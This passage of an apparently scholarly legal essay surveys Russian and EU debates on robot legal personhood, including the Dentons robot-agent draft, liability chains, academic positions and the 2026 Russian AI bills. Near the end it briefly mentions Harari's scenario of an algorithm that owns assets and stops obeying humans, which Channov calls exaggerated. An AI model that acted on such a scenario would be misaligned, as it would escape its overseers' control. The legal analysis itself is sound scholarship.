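Amelin, Channov and colleagues (2022) set a stricter condition in *Transformation of Legal Personality*. A robot would become a legal person only if a special registration made it individually identifiable and it had separate property that met a legal standard. They also suggest a compensation fund for each robot or series, sized according to its hardware, software, uses and how far people can control it. The fund would have to be filled before the robot could start work, and refilled after any payout before it could continue.

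This would address the one-rouble robot-agent, and with individual registration creditors would know which machine they were dealing with. It would also cost more, since the authority would have to track every machine and calculate a suitable fund. For small delivery robots, the administration might cost more than it was worth. A cheaper compromise would be a fixed minimum for each model, with proof of payment when the owner makes the announcement.

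### Robot-agents that possess other robot-agents

Article 127.2 allows one robot-agent to possess another, including as its owner. The possessing robot-agent is liable under Article 1079, regardless of fault, for harm caused by the dangerous activity.

This could undo the pedestrian's protection in case (b). Suppose the hospital sets up a warehouse robot-agent with 500,000 roubles, and the warehouse robot-agent leases the delivery robot-agent. If the delivery robot-agent then injures the pedestrian, its possessor is the warehouse robot-agent, which has only that 500,000. The hospital is liable for the warehouse robot-agent only up to the property it handed over, which is the same 500,000. On this reading, the hospital has cut its exposure by 300,000 roubles by having the warehouse robot-agent lease the delivery robot-agent. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this. The state authority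 could forbid such arrangements under its power to restrict robot-agents' activities, but the printed text does not forbid them.

Article 127.2 does contain a fallback, but for a different problem. It applies when doubts about who owns or possesses a robot-agent cannot be resolved, for instance because a technical failure has destroyed the records. The last human or company whose position is beyond doubt then counts as its owner or possessor. If the warehouse robot-agent's records were lost and nobody could tell whether it had leased the delivery robot-agent, the hospital would count as the possessor and would owe the pedestrian the full 800,000 roubles. If the records clearly showed the lease, the fallback would not apply and the hospital would pay less.

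The rule on court representation has no such fallback. Only a human or a company that owns a robot-agent may represent it in court, so nobody could represent a robot-agent owned by another robot-agent.

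## Whether a robot can be a legal person: the arguments and the course Russian law took

Arkhipov and Naumov argued for the robot-agent by analogy with companies. If companies are creations of the legal order, they reasoned, legislators can create another kind of legal person for machines when they have a reason to. They doubted that the question was pressing yet, but they saw a new difficulty. According to Uvarkin, they noted in another of their 2017 articles that a legal entity is an intellectual construction, whereas a robot is a program built into a thing, and things are property.

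### The person in law as a mask

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis reach a similar position through legal history. They argue that for Roman jurists a *persona* was a role, not the human being who played it. A slave was human but not a *persona*, and the jurists wrote of wearing or bearing a *persona*, never of being one. The belief that the role and the human being are the same took hold only in the nineteenth century, largely through the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who held that only living people could really be subjects of rights.

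Their examples include Hindu idols, which Indian courts treat as legal persons. An idol can own property, sue and be sued. The person who looks after it acts for it in court, with powers like those of someone managing a child's inheritance. In 2000 India's Supreme Court also recognised the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, as a legal person. By contrast, a human ascetic who renounces the world loses legal capacity. In the early twentieth century some countries treated ships as persons. The American jurist Bryant Smith explained in 1928 that this was an effective way to control the ship's owner and other people, though it did not change how the ship behaved.

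These cases show that legislators and courts can grant legal personhood to almost anything. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis would decide whether to grant it to robots by weighing the costs and benefits, a test they take from the American judge Richard Posner, who proposed it for animals. They see the main benefit in cases of unforeseeable harm. If a self-learning drone injures someone, the manufacturer pays if the software was defective, and the owner pays if the owner trained the drone badly. But a machine that learns is never fully predictable, so it may be very hard to link the injury to either of them. A robot with its own funds, perhaps from insurance, could then compensate the victim. They see little reason to make a robot a legal person if it could not pay.

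The drone example is weaker in Russia than it first appears, because if the drone counts as a source of increased danger, the victim can claim from its possessor without tracing the cause. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis also mention two alternatives that could work without a new kind of legal person: compulsory registration with liability insurance, and a rule that whoever controls the machine is always liable for it, as an employer is for staff. They give no figures to show that legal personality would be cheaper than either.

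They were not worried about the Dentons draft because they took its robot-agents to be fairly simple contracting programs of a kind businesses had used for decades. They compared them with the "electronic agents" in a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts. But the official commentary on that convention attributes a program's acts to the person on whose behalf it runs, whereas the draft creates a new debtor. The draft also excludes programs without a body.

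### Whether a person in law needs a will

In a 2024 speech that Uvarkin quotes, Valery Zorkin, the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, said that legal doctrine had always tied the subject of law to will and interest. Without them, in his view, artificial intelligence cannot be a subject in any sense.

Uvarkin argues that a machine has a will only if it sets its own goals and can refuse other people's, even if it can work for hours without help. Uvarkin's examples include two Facebook chatbots from 2017 that were assigned to negotiate with each other and developed their own language while doing so. The language was a means of carrying out the task, whereas refusing to negotiate would have been a sign of autonomy.

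Gadzhiev and Voinikanis argue that legal personality does not depend on will, consciousness or interests. They cite cases such as the Hindu idol, which is a person in Indian law even though, like a robot, it sets no goals.

Part of the disagreement is about what "will" means. Sergei Channov, a co-author of the proposal for robot compensation funds, distinguishes two meanings in *Робот (система искусственного интеллекта) как субъект (квазисубъект) права* ("Robot (Artificial Intelligence System) as a Subject (Quasi-Subject) of Law", 2022). The first is self-awareness, which no existing robot has, and the second is the ability to set a goal and overcome obstacles on the way, which many robots already have. The second meaning is so broad that a robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a chair to reach its dock might qualify.

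Channov does not think that having a will is enough to make something a legal person. Roman slaves had wills but were not legal persons. But a will is the only feature that legislators cannot grant. They can give a robot a registration number, property and duties, but can only establish whether it has a will.

The civil-law scholar Sergei Sarbash wrote in a 2018 book on robot law, which Arkhipov co-wrote, that civil law would have a new subject if robots came to have free will and interests of their own. Uvarkin quotes this in support of Zorkin but is much less open to the possibility. Uvarkin accepts that an AI with its own will and interests could in theory appear, but thinks it would not serve the needs of human society. People become subjects of law through relations of equality, respect and reciprocity with each other, and Uvarkin finds it wholly implausible that they would relate to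 an AI in this way.

The lack of a will cannot be Uvarkin's only objection if legislators should refuse legal personhood even to a machine that has one. Uvarkin also asks what purpose an electronic person would serve and whether society needs one. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis propose a similar test, and on this point they and Uvarkin differ mainly about the result.

One objection Anisimov lists is that a robot has no interests of its own to protect, because the profit, safety and convenience at stake all belong to people. This is a good reason not to give robots rights for their own benefit, but the ship was a legal person for other people's benefit, and the robot-agent could be one too.

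### Whether there must be humans behind it

Uvarkin objects to comparing robots with companies because people ultimately form a company's will, however complicated the governing bodies through which it acts under Article 53 of the Civil Code. Channov agrees that lawyers abstract a company's will from the wills of people, so a robot cannot acquire a will by analogy with a company.

This objection is stronger against a fully independent machine than against the robot-agent, which normally has a human or a company to manage and represent it. The Hindu idol also has a human caretaker who acts for it, although no group of people makes up the idol. Anisimov gives a newer example, New Zealand's Whanganui River, which is a legal person with human representatives.

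Much therefore depends on why humans are needed. A representative is enough if somebody only has to answer letters and appear in court. But the draft fails if a human has to make the decisions behind each contract, because the possessor may set only the spending limit and leave the robot-agent to choose the supplier. A robot-agent that belongs to another robot-agent doesn't even have a representative.

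Such a chain of ownership is also the closest the draft comes to a scenario feared by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Channov quotes, in which an algorithm owns a transport empire or a venture fund and no longer obeys human beings. Channov finds this exaggerated, because a machine will not stop following commands just because someone tells it that it is now a subject of law. He gives a reasonable answer about obedience but does not address ownership, which depends on the law and not on the software.

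Channov proposes treating robots as "quasi-subjects", which receive some elements of legal personality for convenience but not the full status. Lawyers have used the term for nations, families and workforces. Another Russian scholar, E. V. Ponomareva, holds that quasi-subjects generally have rights but no duties. Channov reverses this for robots, making duties necessary and rights optional, because the aim is to settle who is liable. Full personality would bring no clear advantage and might start a debate about a robot's right to electricity or to protection from cruelty.

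The robot-agent, with debts of its own but only limited legal capacity, already looks much like a quasi-subject.

### Whether separate property helps those owed money

Yevgeny Sukhanov (2026), a civil-law professor at Moscow State University, gives property more weight than will. In *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте и гражданско-правовые проблемы цифровизации* ("A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization"), he argues that anyone taking part in civil-law dealings needs property from which to pay debts. AI, unlike a company, has no such property, so he concludes that it cannot be a legal person. He suspects that proposals to make it one arise because developers and operators want to shift their own liability to the machine.

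But a new company also has no property until its founders contribute some, and the draft would let an owner do the same for a robot. Sukhanov's argument rules out legal personhood for a robot without property more clearly than for a robot-agent with 500,000 roubles. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis largely agree with Sukhanov about robots without property.

A stronger objection, from Uvarkin, is that a company can already set money aside for a machine's debts. The hospital with the delivery robot, for example, could form a subsidiary, give it 500,000 roubles and let it lease the robot. Unlike the robot-agent, the subsidiary would be a debtor the supplier could look up in a register and always sue.

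The draft's possible advantage is lower cost. A business that wanted a separate fund for each of a thousand robots would otherwise need a thousand subsidiaries. Under the draft, it would need one registered model and a thousand announcements. But the business could also put all the robots into one subsidiary, and their creditors would then share a larger fund.

Injured people need more protection than suppliers, because they never chose to deal with the machine. Uvarkin fears that an electronic person would merely release those who really caused the harm from liability. Anisimov reports that supporters of the idea want a compulsory insurance fund for each robot, so that a victim could claim without having to establish who was at fault. The fund would help, but it does not require the robot to be a legal person, just as car insurance does not require the car to be one. A robot's separate property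 helps victims if it adds to what humans already owe them, but harms them if it replaces that liability.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament raised a similar idea in a resolution of 16 February 2017, two months after Dentons announced its draft. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long term. For the present, the resolution left responsibility with humans. As Gadzhiev and Voinikanis summarise it, future legislation could impose liability regardless of fault or place it on whoever had been able to reduce the risk.

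The resolution and the draft used legal personality for almost opposite purposes. Under the resolution, an electronic person would have had to compensate for any damage it caused. Under the draft, a robot-agent would mainly be liable under its contracts, while its possessor would normally pay for accidents with a dangerous machine. The Parliament also had only the most sophisticated robots in mind, whereas the draft set no such threshold.

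The idea met strong opposition. In the debate, Gilles Lebreton, a member of the Parliament, objected that it would free manufacturers and users from responsibility, and that no artificial intelligence could compare with the spiritual existence of a human being. The rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, replied that the resolution only asked the Commission to study the options. A 2016 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee had already warned that making unconscious machines legal persons could reduce humanity to the level of a machine and lead to robots with a right to life, dignity and even a pension. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis thought this warning exaggerated, because a robot could be a person for one purpose and only in certain legal relations.

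According to Anisimov, hundreds of scientists, engineers and lawyers also signed an open letter to the Commission against the proposal. The Parliament's 2019 resolution on AI and robotics no longer mentioned a special status. In October 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems had no human consciousness and neither had nor needed legal personality. The EU's AI regulation, which the Parliament adopted in March 2024 and the Council approved that May, has no provisions on legal personality for AI and instead places duties on the suppliers and users of high-risk systems.

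### What Russian lawmakers took up

Russian lawmakers also treated AI as a technology that people and companies are responsible for, and did not adopt the concept of the robot-agent. Russian law already treated machines as property, so the lawmakers' approach does not show that the 2016 draft influenced them, even through its rule on robots as property.

The government's 2020 policy concept on AI and robotics, which covered the period to 2024, is only weak evidence about the legal status of robots in general. Uvarkin cites its passage on finance, which lists trading robots among the uses of AI and calls for specific rules for each area of use. That passage treats the trading robot as a tool of the financial industry.

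On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published the next major text, a bill on the state regulation of AI. Ilya Pashchenko (2026), in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте* ("Artificial Intelligence Bill"), calls it the first officially published AI bill from a federal executive body. It assigned duties to model developers, system operators, service owners and users. For instance, developers had to model potential risks, and service owners had to agree with users on who would own the generated material. Pashchenko criticises the bill for leaving risk criteria, safety requirements and model assessment procedures to later regulations.

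Sukhanov thought almost the only merit of the bill was that it did not declare AI a new subject of law. He had doubts even about this, because one article protected works "created by an automated system", which one could read as indirectly recognizing AI as an author.

Sukhanov objected mainly to the bill's liability rules. Developers, operators and service owners would pay only if they knew, or should have known, that the harmful result was possible, and each would pay in proportion to fault. If a robot caused a pedestrian 800,000 roubles of harm, and a court found the developer three-quarters at fault and the operator one-quarter, the pedestrian could claim 600,000 roubles from the developer and 200,000 from the operator. The pedestrian would lose the 600,000 if the developer were bankrupt. Under the Civil Code's rule on joint liability, the pedestrian could claim the full 800,000 from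 either.

Sukhanov would therefore treat AI as a source of increased danger, with strict liability for its possessor and, under certain conditions, its developer. He relies on the same 2010 Supreme Court wording that the Dentons lawyers borrowed, but applies it to AI in general and not only to some robots. The wording suits a heavy delivery robot better than a translation program, which is also hard to control fully but rarely injures anyone.

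On 23 April 2026 the presidential council on civil legislation concluded that it could not support the bill. Sukhanov describes the bill as already before the Duma, but according to the State Duma, the government bill that its council circulated on 25 June was about support for AI development. The March text is therefore evidence of what the ministry proposed, but its duties and liability rules did not necessarily become law.

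At its first reading in July, the new bill covered large foundation models, which it defined as computer programs with at least a billion parameters that can perform many different tasks. In the definition reported by the Moskva news agency, these programs work towards goals set by a human. Under Uvarkin's test, that alone would disqualify them as subjects of law.

Izvestia reported on 9 July that the Duma had passed the bill. If the upper house approved it and the president signed it, it would take effect in September, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027. On 27 November Vedomosti reported that the ministry and industry specialists had prepared a package of documents on regulating and developing large foundation models, which suggests that the law was in force by then.
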